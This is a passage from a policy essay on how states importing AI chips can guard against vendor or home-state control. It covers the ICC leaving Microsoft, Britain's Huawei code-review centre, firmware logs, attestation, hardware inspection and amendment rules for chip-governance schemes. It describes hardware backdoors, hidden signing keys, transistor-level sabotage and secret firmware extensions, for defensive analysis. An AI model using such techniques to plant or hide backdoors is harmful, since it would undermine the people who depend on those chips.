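Some customers do leave, and Microsoft lost a prominent one, the ICC, over an act that it denied committing. In 2025 the court confirmed that it would replace Microsoft Office with openDesk, an open-source office package, according to Digital Watch's *ICC to replace Microsoft Office with European open-source platform*. heise online's *International Criminal Court Kicks Out Microsoft* connects the decision to the American sanctions. By September 2026 the court had stopped using Microsoft's software, according to a Financial Times article relayed by Nieuws.nl's *ICC bereidt zich voor op meer sancties VS, gestopt met Microsoft* (2026).

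The German government owns ZenDiS, the company that develops openDesk and is trying to make public bodies less dependent on American technology, according to DW. This suggests that one official losing access to email can affect sales well beyond that official's institution.

Other buyers mostly kept their suppliers and took precautions. Nayara turned to the Indian provider Rediff for email, but it dropped its lawsuit once Microsoft's services returned, and there is no public sign that it later left Microsoft. Ruter kept its more than 100 Yutong buses. It began to delay and inspect remote updates and planned local firewalls, according to Particle.news' *Oslo Probe Finds Remote Access on Chinese E-Buses, Triggering Fixes and Reviews*. It also promised stricter security requirements, Fortune (2025) reported. Ruter can also cut the manufacturer's connection to a bus by removing its SIM card.

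Two American allies said in March 2025 that they were reconsidering their fighter purchases, according to Breaking Defense (2025). But a country that already flies F-35s cannot replace them quickly, and would have to retrain its pilots and mechanics to fly and maintain a different jet.

Buyers' responses seem to depend on how good their alternatives are. The ICC replaced its office software, for which open-source substitutes already existed, about 16 months after the first report about Khan's email. A cloud company that rents out Nvidia chips has no easy substitute, so Nvidia would lose little by angering it while demand exceeds supply.

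Microsoft has nevertheless changed what it offers because it fears for its reputation. Heise online, citing a German business magazine, reported that Microsoft's lawyers concluded in 2025 that customers must decide which employees get access, so that Microsoft would not have to close accounts in future cases like Khan's. Milward also described contracts in which Microsoft promises to defend government customers in American courts, and a version of its cloud that can run disconnected for a time. These measures would help a customer gain time or keep some services running, but none would allow Microsoft to defy an order that the courts had upheld.

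Commercial interests may restrain the home state too. A State Department spokesperson said that sanctions often include exemptions that serve American economic interests and national security, according to Sputnik's report on the ICC's software licence. The US government may not have wanted to frighten other foreign buyers of American software. However, the court had already replaced Microsoft's office software by then, so a ban would have achieved less than it might have a year earlier. The exemption is therefore weak evidence that the US government would spare a customer it could seriously harm.

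Reputation also restrains a vendor only when customers know what it did. Nayara and the ICC's staff noticed at once that a service had stopped, and they had a company to blame. If an update made chips slightly slower in one country and operators there mistook the slowdown for a fault, the vendor would lose no sales over it.

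## Whether an importing state can check an update

A right to approve updates, alone or with other states, would protect a country from a hidden slowdown or lock only if its engineers could find the hidden feature before the country approved the update. They could read the firmware's source code, rebuild the update file from that code, look the file up in a public log, and query each chip to see which file it is running. The best evidence on reading and rebuilding code comes from Britain, which spent years checking telecoms equipment from the Chinese company Huawei.

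### Reading and rebuilding the source code

Source code is the form of a program that people write and read. A compiler translates it into the machine instructions that a chip runs. A reviewer with the source can search for code that checks the chip's location, compares its serial number with a list or counts down to a date.

Deliberate flaws are harder to recognise than openly written restrictions. A programmer could leave out one check on the length of an incoming message, and anyone who knew about the gap could use it to take over the chip. If a reviewer found the gap, the vendor could call it a mistake, and most such gaps are mistakes.

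Importing states cannot review Nvidia's GPU firmware in this way, because Nvidia keeps its source code secret.

Even with full access, a reviewer sees only the code that the vendor hands over, and the vendor could ship something else. A reproducible build would let the state detect this. The state compiles the source itself, using the same compiler and settings as the vendor. It then removes the signature, which only the vendor can produce, from the vendor's file and compares that file with its own. If the two are identical, the signed file came from the source that the state reviewed.

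Many updates fail this test even though they were built from the source code provided, because compilers may insert the current time or arrange the code differently on each run. A match also doesn't show that the code is safe. The computer scientist Ken Thompson showed in 1984 that an altered compiler can add a backdoor that appears in no source code. If the state used the vendor's altered compiler, its own build would contain the same backdoor and match the update.

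### Britain's Huawei evaluation centre

The Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre opened in Banbury, Oxfordshire, in November 2010 under an agreement between Huawei and the British government. Huawei owned the centre, but its staff needed the same security clearance as British intelligence officers. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, decided which products the centre examined. This let people whom Britain trusted read Huawei's code while Huawei protected its trade secrets.

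The centre had 39 staff at the end of 2020, according to the *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2021*. The head of the NCSC chaired the Oversight Board, and a Huawei executive was deputy chair. The accounting firm Ernst & Young checked each year that the centre could work independently of Huawei's headquarters.

The centre found many problems by reading the code. In 2018 it completed 39 product evaluations and reported several hundred vulnerabilities and other issues to British operators (HCSEC Oversight Board, 2019). Some were as basic as default passwords. The NCSC did not believe that Chinese state interference had caused the defects, but an attacker could still have used them.

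The centre had much less success matching the source to the products. Eight years after opening, it still could not confirm that the code it had read was the code running in British networks. Huawei had supplied four products for a matching trial, but only one, a piece of broadband equipment, had a repeatable build. No British operator could install the version built because it depended on other software versions that were not in use.

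The centre traced the failure to Huawei's build process. Build machines contained leftovers from earlier work, some compilers gave inconsistent results, and components with the same version number differed. The NCSC had demanded better control of these things since 2010, and Huawei had rejected a critical report from the centre in 2016.

Huawei promised to spend $2 billion over five years on improving its software engineering. The HCSEC Oversight Board called this a budget for "as yet unspecified activities". In its *Media Statement Regarding the 2019 HCSEC Oversight Board Report*, Huawei said it took the concerns very seriously and would use them to guide the improvements.

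A post on a cryptography mailing list, *UK "HCSEC" UK-cleared engineers try to prove Huawei gear secure*, objected that the board was holding Huawei to a standard that firmware developers rarely met. If so, an importing state should not assume that Nvidia could supply reproducible firmware on request, even if it wanted to.

A year later the centre had matched source code to product for eight builds, according to the HCSEC Oversight Board (2020), but each match was still "a bespoke project" and not a normal result of Huawei's process. Britain's four operators were running five versions of the same 5G base station, and the centre had to analyse each one. Huawei's fix for a set of critical flaws in its broadband equipment introduced another major problem, so reviewers could not safely approve fixes without checking them.

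Huawei then promised matching builds for all official releases of its carrier products sold in Britain from December 2020. Outsiders cannot tell whether it kept this promise. The 2021 report covered only the year to December 2020 and found "no overall improvement" in software quality in that period. City AM's *Dorries blamed as Huawei watchdog report goes unpublished for two years* reported that the government had published none since. The board no longer exists, according to TelcoTitans' *UK government shutters Huawei oversight committee despite continued presence*.

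American sanctions did more to end Huawei's role in British 5G than anything the reviewers found. In May 2019 the United States put Huawei on a trade blacklist. Because Huawei owned the evaluation centre, the listing covered it too and delayed some of its tools and equipment. Huawei moved the centre into a separate company in November 2020 to escape the listing. The NCSC also had to plan in case Washington tightened or lifted the restrictions without warning.

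As Huawei redesigned its products to avoid American parts, the centre expected to need far more hardware analysis to give the same confidence. In 2022 the UK government ordered 35 operators to remove Huawei equipment from public 5G networks by the end of 2027. Its *Legal notices issued to 35 UK operators as government responds to consultation* (2022) said the NCSC could no longer manage the equipment's security because of the sanctions. A minister said in March 2025 that the removal was on course, according to Parallel Parliament's *Draft Electronic Communications (Networks and Services) (Designated Vendor Directions) (Penalties) Order 2025* (2025).

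Britain has since moved further towards excluding suppliers. In August 2026 the government sought powers to make companies in other critical sectors, including data centres, stop using a vendor's products. It might do so without naming the vendor publicly (Martin, 2026, *UK government seeks powers to secretly block risky tech suppliers*).

The British centre had to wait longer for some tools because of a dispute between the vendor and a third country. An importing state that set up a similar centre for Nvidia's firmware would be more exposed, because it would probably use American tools to review American chips. The US government could then obstruct the review and withhold the firmware at the same time.

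### A public log of signed updates

A public log would let an importing state see whether it was getting the same firmware as everyone else. The vendor would add the hash of each release to the log, which nobody could secretly edit. Nvidia could do this without revealing any source code.

Such logs usually combine the hashes in a Merkle tree. The log hashes neighbouring entries in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, until a single root hash represents the whole list. Google's *Pixel Binary Transparency* (2023), which describes a log for the company's phones, explains two checks this allows. An inclusion proof shows that a particular file is in the log. It needs about log₂(N) hashes for N entries, or about 20 for a million. A consistency proof shows that the log has only grown and no earlier entry has changed.

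Google leaves these checks to the user on Pixel phones. That might be enough for a careful data-centre operator, who installs Nvidia's updates by hand and could look up each file in the log first. But user checks would not catch firmware that a contractor installed or that came on a replacement part. A special version can be reliably exposed only if the chip itself refuses any firmware without proof that it is in the log.

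Google's *Firmware Transparency* demonstrates how a log exposes malicious firmware, using a simulated device and an imaginary hacker. When the hacker overwrites the firmware, the device does not start because the hash is wrong. The hacker corrects the hash, but then the signature fails. The hacker then signs the file with a stolen key, which would be enough on most devices today, but this device still rejects the file because it is not in the log. The device accepts the file only after the hacker adds it to the log, where everyone watching can see it.

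The same protection would work against a government that secretly ordered the vendor to sign a special version. In *Binaries Under Doormats*, davek gives such orders as one reason Google expanded its log for Android software. Google now says that if one of its Android applications released after 1 May 2026 is missing from this log, the company did not intend to release it.

However, a log does not show what a file does. In Google's demonstration, the monitoring program finds the malicious file by searching for the word "H4x0r3d", which a real attacker would leave out. *Contour* (2017), a design for software logs, assigns the testing of each file to separate monitors, and somebody would have to do that work for chips. The log would also not reveal a restriction that was in everyone's file but took effect only on chips with certain serial numbers.

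The log's operator could also show one list to Malaysia and another to everyone else. *Software Distribution Transparency and Auditability* (2017) proposes that logs record each other's root hashes, which would expose conflicting versions. Importing states could similarly keep their own copies of the log and compare them.

As with a multiple-signature requirement, Nvidia would have to build the refusal into new chips, because it could later remove a check that existed only in firmware.

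### Attestation run by the importing state

Reviewing a file does not prove that the chips are running it. Remote attestation addresses this by having each chip report hashes of its firmware. If the importing state had rebuilt the firmware from source, it could compare the reported hashes with its own instead of Nvidia's. It would then notice if a replacement GPU arrived with different firmware or an administrator installed an unapproved version.

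Nvidia is no longer the only company that offers to verify these reports. Intel (2026) describes a service that can check H100 and B200 GPUs together with the virtual machine that uses them. But Intel is also American, so its service would not help a state worried about American law. Confident Security's *Open-Sourcing go-nvtrust* announces an open-source program that collects the reports but sends them to Nvidia's service for verification.

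A state could write its own verifier and run it on an isolated network with stored copies of Nvidia's certificates. The state would still have to trust those certificates, which link each chip's secret key to Nvidia. A dishonest vendor could keep a copy of a key it had certified and use it to sign false reports. Attestation also depends on the chip measuring its firmware accurately, using a circuit that the vendor designed.

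### Altered hardware and extra keys

A vendor might still be able to disable a chip even if the importing state had reviewed every line of its firmware and rebuilt it perfectly. Chinese state media described a hidden circuit that could cut a chip's power, and no firmware review would find such a circuit.

The vendor could also store an extra accepted key on the chip during manufacture. Suppose a chip should accept only updates signed by both Nvidia and a Malaysian agency. If the factory had stored a third key that could approve updates alone, whoever held it could bypass Malaysia's veto. The approved firmware would contain nothing malicious, because the extra key would matter only when someone used it to install other firmware.

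Testing cannot rule out such a key. Engineers can sign files with wrong keys and confirm that the chip rejects them, but there are far too many possible keys to try them all. To rule one out, they would have to read the chip's permanent memory directly and check that no other circuit could approve an update. Accurate attestation would reveal the unapproved firmware once it was running, which might be too late if the firmware was designed only to shut the chip down.

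### Open designs and paired processors

An open hardware design gives inspectors something to compare the chip with. For this reason, Petrie and Aarne want the guarantee processor in their flexHEG proposal to be open source. They expect auditors to find it harder to verify firmware on a proprietary chip. Building the guarantee processor into the AI chip would make it harder to bypass, but spreading its functions throughout the chip would make it harder to audit. Petrie and Aarne suggest keeping those functions in separate blocks whose designs the manufacturer could publish.

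Two open security processors exist. OpenTitan is a complete design for a small chip that checks a computer's firmware at start-up. Google, one of its main backers, announced in February 2025 that the Taiwanese company Nuvoton had begun making production chips from it. Caliptra is a block that companies can build into their own larger chips. According to the CHIPS Alliance (2025), the industry group that hosts the project, Caliptra's hardware design and firmware are public, outside auditors have reviewed it, and AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia govern it. ABI Research reports that cloud infrastructure already uses Caliptra and that a newer release adds encryption designed to resist quantum computers.

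Neither design would open a whole AI chip to inspection. If Nvidia put Caliptra in a GPU, outsiders could study the part that checks signatures, but the firmware that manages the GPU could remain closed. Anyone may contribute to Caliptra, but four American companies control its main technical decisions. A state that wanted a say in the design would have to persuade those companies or maintain its own version.

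Publishing a design does not remove every suspicion either. Aarne and Petrie mention Dual_EC_DRBG, a public American standard for generating random numbers that many experts believe the National Security Agency deliberately weakened. In 2007 two Microsoft researchers showed that whoever had chosen certain constants in it could have kept a secret number for predicting its output. Reviewers could read the constants but not tell how the agency had picked them. Aarne and Petrie therefore want rival states to design new parts together and justify each choice as they go.

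If rivals would not cooperate that closely, each bloc could build its own guarantee processor to the same specification. Everything would pass through both processors, and the device would lock if their outputs differed. A backdoor in the American processor that released secret data would fail, because the Chinese processor would not produce the same output. A third country such as Malaysia could trust the pair as long as the two blocs did not conspire.

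Pairing processors protects against hidden permissions much better than against a shutdown. If the device locks whenever the processors disagree, either bloc could stop it by making its own processor give a wrong answer. An importing state that feared an American kill switch would have to fear a Chinese one too. A different design could keep the chip running and report the disagreement, but it would no longer block the backdoor.

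The blocs would also have to agree on the part that compares the outputs and on an enclosure to protect it. Aarne and Petrie suggest placing one bloc's enclosure inside the other's. They think the added expense would be tolerable if it raised security from, for example, 5% to 10% of the device's cost. The AI chip between the two processors would still come from one vendor.

### Inspecting a random sample of chips

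An importing state can look for altered hardware by taking apart a random sample of its chips. Inspectors would test how each chip behaves, then photograph its circuits layer by layer under a microscope and compare them with the design. This usually destroys the chip, so they can examine only a few.

Aarne and Petrie suggest testing about 1 in 1,000 finished devices. If p is the share of devices tested and n is the number of altered ones, the chance of picking at least one altered device is

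1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With 1,000 altered devices and p = 0.001, this is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. With 100 altered devices, it is about 10%.

| Altered devices | Chance of picking at least one, testing 1 in 1,000 | Testing 1 in 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 10% |
| 100 | 10% | 63% |
| 1,000 | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| 3,000 | 95% | Over 99.9% |

These figures assume that inspectors always recognise an altered device when they examine one. If they recognised only half, the chance of catching a batch of 1,000 would fall from 63% to about 39%. The assumption is optimistic because, as Georg Becker and colleagues showed in 2013, a manufacturer could sabotage a circuit by changing the electrical properties of a few transistors while leaving all the visible wiring intact. Another team later detected such changes with an electron microscope, but inspectors would have to know to look for them.

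The sample must also be random. If the vendor could choose or predict which chips would be inspected, it could make sure those chips were unaltered. Aarne and Petrie also propose distributing finished devices to customers at random, so that nobody could direct an altered batch to one country. An importing state cannot arrange random distribution alone, but it can draw its own sample after delivery.

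Sampling works best against a direct shutdown, the threat that worries importing states most. To shut down a data centre of 10,000 chips directly, a vendor would need to alter most of them, so inspectors would probably find the change in the first few they opened. A spy might need only one altered chip to steal a valuable AI model. Even if 100 of the 10,000 chips were altered, inspectors would have to examine about 300 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one. Examining that many would destroy about $9 million worth of hardware, assuming each chip costs $30,000.

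Inspectors also lack a design to compare current Nvidia chips against. Comparing the chips with one another might reveal a few that differ, but not a circuit that Nvidia had put in all of them.

### AI tools and review by smaller states

Few importing states could assemble a team like Britain's. The Huawei centre had 38 staff at the end of 2018 and completed about one product evaluation per employee that year. The NCSC aimed to examine each relevant product every two years. A state that took that long over each firmware release would leave its data centres without security fixes. AI models in 2026 can search code for flaws much faster than people, so they might let a small ministry review a release within days.

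The Huawei centre's experience is mixed evidence that better tools would help. Its analysts already used software to scan equipment that was too complex to read by hand. In 2019 the centre reported significantly more problems, partly because it had become more effective, but the board still offered only limited assurance. Repairs were much slower than discovery. By the end of that year, Huawei and the operators had updated or replaced only 17% of the many circuit boards that used an outdated operating system.

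AI could probably help most by comparing each release with the previous one and explaining every change. This would have been difficult for Huawei's products, because a single patch could alter much of the code. A buyer with enough bargaining power could ask Nvidia for smaller updates and an explanation of each change.

Smaller states could also share the work of checking updates. The NCSC wanted Huawei to sell the same version everywhere so that Britain could benefit from other countries' reviews, but Huawei never proved that it did. Nvidia already releases one firmware archive for all owners of its H100 and H200 servers, so a flaw that Indian reviewers found would also affect the same servers in Malaysia.

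But accidental flaws are easier to find than something a capable opponent has hidden. The vendor's engineers could run the same AI tools on their own code and rewrite a hidden restriction until none of the tools detected it. If the reviewing state used an American model over the internet, it would also depend on the vendor's home state for the review. It could reduce this risk by running models from several countries on its own machines.

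A state could test how far to trust such a review by having one team hide restrictions in sample firmware, some obvious and some disguised as ordinary errors, and counting how many another team found with AI tools. There seems to be no public test of this kind on GPU firmware. Until there is, it is reasonable to think AI tools could help small states find accidental flaws and openly written restrictions, but unproven that they could help find deliberate, well-hidden ones. The tools would still need Nvidia's source code, or at least firmware files they could decode.

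## Amendment rules under disagreement

An importing state that finds a hidden restriction in an update can refuse to sign it. Its chips will keep running if the firmware already on them has no expiry date, but otherwise they may stop when that firmware expires. Expiry dates and the rules for extending them can therefore matter to an importer as much as a veto.

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements. Six include a way to stop chips, through kill switches, licences that chips need in order to run, or both. The comparison covers only technical feasibility and leaves out objections based on sovereignty. Aarne and Petrie discuss in more detail what should happen when the states behind such an agreement fall out.

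### Voluntary and expiring updates

Voluntary updates protect an importer from rules it never accepted, but they also let a company cheat by not installing this year's limits and training a model under last year's looser ones.

Expiring updates solve that problem. With the three-month lifetime that Aarne and Petrie use as an example, every chip still working would be on the current rules within that time.

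Ordinary software also uses expiry dates, but to guard against what *Software Distribution Transparency and Auditability* calls a freeze attack, in which an attacker who controls a download server keeps offering an outdated version with known security holes. The Update Framework, a common system for distributing software, puts an expiry date on the signed lists that describe each release, according to *ASSURED* (2018), a design for updating small devices. When a list expires, the computer stops trusting it and needs a newer one, but its existing programs still run, whereas an AI chip with expired firmware would stop working.

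If a new update needs every approver's signature and the approvers haven't agreed by the expiry date, all the chips lock, including those of states that wanted to sign. Aarne and Petrie warn that one approver could use the deadline to extract excessive concessions. The danger would be greatest if that approver had secretly freed its own chips from the rules, because its refusal would then lock only its rivals' chips.

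With an update lifetime of one month, a new rule reaches everyone quickly, but an importer has at most a month to respond to a refusal. A lifetime of a year gives the importer more time, but also gives more time to anyone who wants to keep using the old rules. Since each update sets its own lifetime, an importer should check it before signing, even if the update otherwise contains only repairs.

Some people might welcome the threat of a shutdown. Aarne and Petrie mention the argument that AI development should proceed only with the consent of all major stakeholders, because it affects the whole world. They think a veto would be more practical if it covered only chips for AI research, while chips that run finished models had permanent permission to run them. An importer whose chips mostly serve banks and hospitals could accept this narrower veto more easily than one with a national AI laboratory.

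### Extending the current rules

A milder design makes it easier to continue the old rules than to introduce new ones. In Aarne and Petrie's version, all approvers must sign a new update, but a smaller number can extend the lifetime of the current one. An extension only needs a later expiry date, so nobody has to review new code. If talks on an update fail, an extension keeps the chips working under rules that everyone once accepted.

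If one signature is enough to extend an old version of the rules, an approver can cheat. For example, all the approvers might sign version 12, which tightens a limit on training. One approver then secretly extends version 11 and leaves it on the chips in some of its data centres. Those chips cannot detect that version 12 exists. Other states have already installed version 12, and rollback protection stops them from returning to version 11.

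Aarne and Petrie offer several remedies, each with a limitation:

- Requiring more signatures makes a secret extension harder, but it also makes refusal more powerful. If there are only three approvers and two must sign an extension, any two can threaten the third with a shutdown.
- Remote attestation can show which version a chip is running, but a state could claim that some chips were lost in transit when they are really in a secret data centre.
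- Each approver could keep its private key inside a guarantee processor that numbers or dates everything it signs and refuses to sign conflicting files. Nobody has worked out the details, and other states would need confidence that no second copy of the key existed.

*Keeping Authorities "Honest or Bust" with Decentralized Witness Cosigning (2015)*, a paper on internet security, proposes that computers accept an authority's signature only if many independent witnesses have signed the same statement. If chips applied this test to extensions, an approver could no longer extend old firmware in secret. The witnesses would gain some power to block extensions, so the required number should be well below the total. If 10 of 30 witnesses had to sign, 21 would have to refuse in order to block an extension.

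### An example with five approvers

The number of signatures needed for an extension determines who can cause a shutdown. The five approvers are again the United States, China, the European Union, India and a bloc of smaller importing states. This time, new rules need all five signatures, firmware expires after three months, and an extension needs m signatures.

The arithmetic is the same as for blocking a new rule, so the number of refusals that causes a lapse is

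r = 6 − m

| Signatures needed to extend (m) | Refusals that cause a lapse | The United States refuses alone | The United States, the EU and India refuse together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | Old rules continue | Old rules continue if China or the bloc signs |
| 3 | 3 | Old rules continue if three others sign | Chips lapse |
| 5 | 1 | Chips lapse | Chips lapse |

Suppose the United States wants every chip to report its location and China vetoes the rule. The United States responds by refusing to extend the current firmware. If an extension needs only one or three approvals (m = 1 or 3), the other approvers can grant it without the United States, and the refusal has no effect. If it needs five (m = 5), every chip in the scheme stops within three months unless China drops its veto.

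American chips would stop too, so carrying out the threat would also hurt the home state. But unlike most importers, the home state could make new chips without the shared rules. It might therefore expect to withstand a lapse better, and importers might give in before the deadline.

A high threshold also makes accidental shutdowns more likely. If each approver had a 5% chance of missing any quarterly deadline, independently of the others, firmware would lapse in about 23% of quarters with m = 5, about 0.1% with m = 3, and about one in three million with m = 1. The 5% is invented, but any small figure would produce a large difference between the thresholds.

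Suppose the United States, the European Union and India act together against China, which in this example imports American chips. With m = 1, China can extend the firmware itself. With m = 3, China and the bloc have only two signatures, so the firmware lapses. The three allies cannot install a new version on their own chips, because that would need China's signature. If every extension has to cover all chips, the allies cannot stop China's chips without also stopping their own.

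Extensions that named particular chips would remove this restraint. With m = 3, the three allies would have enough signatures to extend the firmware on their own chips and let it lapse on China's. With m = 5, they would need China's agreement to extend their own, and with m = 1, they could not stop China from extending its own.

A group that wants to keep its own chips running and block everyone else needs at least m members for the first and at least 6 − m for the second. Three states are therefore enough at m = 3, while m = 2 and m = 4 each require four. With selective extensions, a simple majority is the easiest threshold to turn against one state, even though it looks like a natural compromise. An importer that accepts m = 3 should insist that every extension apply to all chips.

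The calculation also assumes that the approvers decide independently. Madhwal, Lebedev and colleagues (2026), in *Systematizing DAO Governance*, studied blockchain organisations in which token holders vote or delegate their votes. In about two-thirds of the 38 organisations where they could measure it, the largest delegate alone held enough votes to meet the minimum turnout. A similar gap between formal and actual power could appear among states. If two approvers depended heavily on American chips or military protection, the United States might in practice control three signatures.

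A small state such as Malaysia would have only a share of the bloc's vote. A low threshold would still help it if extensions applied to everyone, because an extension from any approver would then also cover Malaysian chips.

### Licences from any one of several states

Operating licences can give importers similar protection without changing the firmware's expiry date. Petrie and colleagues note that a chip could require licences from one, a majority or all of several governments. If one is enough, an importer that can issue licences itself can keep its chips running even if foreign governments refuse to license them.

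Under this scheme, one lenient government could undermine a rule change as well as license smuggled chips. If India issued licences that accepted version 11, chips could keep using it after the other approvers had moved to version 12, much as they could with a secret extension. To prevent this, the approvers could set a minimum version together and let individual states decide only how long a licence lasts. But a chip with no outside connection would keep applying the old minimum until someone delivered the new one.

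Stolen keys are also more dangerous when any one key is enough to license the chips. If each of five keys had an independent 1% chance of being stolen in a year, the chance of losing at least one would be about 4.9%, and a thief could license every chip with it. If all five had to sign, a thief would need every key, but destroying a single key could stop all the chips.

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) recommends that using a licensing key require several parties to cooperate, so that a single theft is not enough to use it. This is in tension with the rule that any one state can issue a licence. The two can be combined if any state's licence is valid but several separate agencies within that state must approve it.

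The same design shows how much the engineering can affect an importer's position. It would spread thousands of small "security blocks" across a chip, each controlling an operation the chip needs. Each block generates a random number and accepts only a licence issued for that number. A licence adds to the block's allowance, which falls with use, and the block stops working when the allowance reaches zero. The allowance starts at zero whenever the chip powers on.

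An importer therefore could not store licences before a dispute and load them later. A power cut would erase even a month's allowance obtained in advance. The chip must also send its random numbers to the licensing authority, so a link that only lets data into the building would not be enough. Petrie suggests licences that last long enough, for example days, for a broken connection to be restored, with satellite links or couriers as emergency alternatives. A dispute between governments might last longer than that.

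The public keys for checking licences would be part of the circuit, so nobody could later remove a friendly state from the list. That would reassure importers, but it would also prevent anyone from adding a new state or replacing a stolen key. Using different keys for different batches of chips would limit the damage if a key were stolen.

Licences can also expire after a set amount of use instead of on a set date. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* describes licences that allow a fixed number of calculations. During a dispute, an importer could save this allowance for essential services. Running the chips at half their usual rate would make it last twice as long.

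### A permanent minimum of computation

Under a baseline ruleset, a chip whose firmware or licence expires falls back to a permanent set of permitted computations instead of locking. Petrie and colleagues compare this set to a bill of rights. They suggest that small groups of chips with little bandwidth to the outside could run anything, and that larger groups could run specific work that authorities had approved as safe, such as answering questions with a particular AI model.

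If the baseline allowed groups of up to 64 chips, a Malaysian data centre with 10,000 chips could operate as about 156 separate groups. That would be enough for many research projects and business services, but not for training a leading AI model. If a dispute lasted for years and nobody approved new models, the approved ones would also become outdated.

Aarne and Petrie think a generous baseline could make lifetime extensions unnecessary, because expiry would no longer be catastrophic. States might also accept rule changes without a veto, since a state that disliked the new rules could let its chips fall back to the baseline. Major powers would probably still refuse an arrangement that could keep them out of advanced AI research indefinitely.

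Nobody can take the baseline away, which protects owners but also means nobody can reliably repair it. If an owner discovered how to make 156 connected groups look separate, the approvers could write a fix, but an owner who benefited from the flaw would have no reason to install it. Petrie and Aarne identify this as a major drawback of any permanent fallback. They also note that the minimum is hard to set, because a generous one weakens the controls and a very low one gives owners almost nothing.

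Permanently approving a model is similarly risky because researchers might find a dangerous use for it years later. If each state could approve work for its own chips, it could exempt itself from the shared rules.

### Limits on future rules

An importer could accept an updatable chip more readily if some updates were impossible. Petrie and Aarne explain that guaranteeing this requires a part of the chip's logic that no update can change. Such fixed logic can enforce simple numerical limits. For example, a chip could reject any update that set the training limit below 10²⁵ operations, even if every approver had signed it.

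Importers mostly want something harder to define. One example from Aarne and Petrie is a requirement that future rules not advantage or disadvantage particular states, which they doubt anyone could express precisely enough for a chip to check. Rice's theorem, from computer science, is another obstacle because it shows that no general method can decide from a program's code whether the program will behave in a given way. A chip can check that a number is within a range much more easily than it can check that new code is harmless.

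The approvers could avoid this problem by allowing updates to change only numbers. The chip could then enforce strict limits on every update, but it could not receive a new kind of rule or a repair to its code. A mistake in the permanent limit would be just as hard to correct. If that limit prevented updates from setting a threshold below 10²⁵ operations, the approvers could not lower the threshold further, even if AI training became so efficient that 10²⁴ operations were enough for a dangerous model.

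### Rules that can only loosen

A ratchet lets rules become more permissive but never stricter. Aarne and Petrie point out that voluntary updates already have roughly this effect, because an owner will install an update only if it brings some benefit. By that reasoning, Nvidia's current chips nearly have a ratchet, and their owners need not fear a later rule requiring the chips to report to someone before they can run. Individual rules could still become stricter if owners accepted a restriction to get a security fix in the same update.

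Flaws can become permanent, as they can with a baseline. If the first firmware fails to block something it should, owners can keep that version. The approvers also cannot add a new kind of control later, such as an operating licence, even if they discover a danger that justifies one.

Aarne and Petrie suggest that a ratchet might be useful after a major AI accident. New chips might at first block all workloads above a moderate size, and updates would then permit specific types as researchers showed them to be safe. Initially, the new chips would go only to data centres that ran approved models. Owners would want each update because it would let them run more types of workload.

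An importer whose chips started under strict rules would need the approvers' signatures for every new permission, though it would not have the usual fear of new restrictions. If new permissions required unanimity, a home state that wanted to hold back a competitor could keep the competitor's chips under the original limits by refusing to sign.

Restricting access to new models can also encourage updates without a shutdown. In Aarne and Petrie's example, research chips that hold an advanced AI model do not send it to chips with older firmware. An importer that declined the update could keep using its chips but would lose access to new models. This would put pressure on a state that relied on foreign models, but very little on one that trained its own.

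### Notice before a change

Aarne and Petrie's devices mostly determine what happens after a deadline passes. A notice period would give importers time before the deadline. Notice periods are often discussed for blockchains, but applying them to AI chips is an extrapolation.

*Ethical Risk Analysis of L2 Rollups* (Ishmaev, Anceaume and colleagues, 2025) examined 129 projects that process transactions for the Ethereum blockchain. About 86% allowed operators to change the software immediately, without giving users time to withdraw their money under the old rules. Few recorded incidents involved such changes, but the researchers considered the risk serious because users would have no way to leave first. They recommended at least 30 days' notice for non-emergency changes that affect withdrawals, verification or access to data.

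Chip owners cannot withdraw in the same way, because they have already paid for the hardware. With 30 days' notice, a Malaysian data centre could move urgent work elsewhere and its government could negotiate, but the new rule would still take effect. Madhwal and colleagues make the general point that a delay protects people only if someone can notice a problem and stop the change. An importer should therefore ask for a right to cancel during the notice period, perhaps through a cancellation file that the chip accepts from any approver. This would give a state that had already signed the update a second chance to veto it.

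Notice periods could clash with expiring firmware. If the approvers signed an update 10 days before the old version expired, and the chip had to wait 30 days before applying it, the chip would have no valid firmware for 20 days. It would need to extend the old version automatically until the new one took effect.

A deadline for renewals would help too. Petrie and colleagues suggest that states binding their chips to a set of rules for a fixed time could renew the commitment before it expires, so that others have some warning if one plans to leave. Extensions could work the same way. If they were due 45 days before expiry, an importer would have at least 45 days to prepare if one were missed.

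### Emergency patches that expire

Fixes for serious security flaws cannot wait 30 days. Ishmaev and colleagues would allow quick repairs only for narrow faults that anyone can verify, under conditions and a procedure published in advance. A version for chips, which goes beyond their proposal, could let an emergency patch run for 30 days with signatures from three of the five approvers. After that, it would need all five signatures.

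It is hard to decide what the chip should do on day 31 if the other two parties have not signed. If it locked, the patch would create a new shutdown threat. If it kept the patch, a temporary rule would become permanent. If it returned to the old version, it would need an exception to its rollback protection, and attackers could use the flaw again.

For an importer, returning to the old version is probably the least bad choice. The chip could allow a return only after the patch expired, and only to the version installed immediately before the patch. Operators would be vulnerable again, but the approvers would already have had a month to agree on a permanent repair.

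Letting an emergency patch expire also cannot undo all of its effects. Malicious code could destroy a chip's keys on the first day, and they would still be gone when the patch expired a month later. Emergency patches should therefore be voluntary, even if ordinary updates are not. A limit of, say, two emergency patches a year would stop the same three states from renewing a restriction every month under a new name.

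### A ban on rules for particular chips

Some update systems target individual devices for good reasons. *ASSURED* describes one for cars that sends instructions tied to the serial number of each electronic control unit, since a car's many units need different software. The same method could be used on AI chips to slow down one country's data centres.

A strict ban on device-specific rules would go further than the common rulesets that Petrie and colleagues describe. The guarantee processor could enforce the ban by hiding the chip's serial number, identity key and location from the part of the firmware that applies the rules. A list of forbidden serial numbers would then have no effect. The ban would also have to cover lifetime extensions; otherwise, three states could use them selectively, as in the example with m = 3.

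Such a ban could not stop a rule that targeted a country indirectly, for example by restricting a chip sold mainly to that country, as the H20 was to China, or a type of software used mostly there.

The ban would also remove some useful powers. Aarne and Petrie discuss a case where a state reports some chips missing and other states may suspect it of hiding them. Refusing licences for those chips would reassure everyone that nobody was using them. A compromise would allow device-specific rules only with all five signatures. China could then agree to disable chips it had really lost but block an attempt to disable those it still used.

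### How the designs compare

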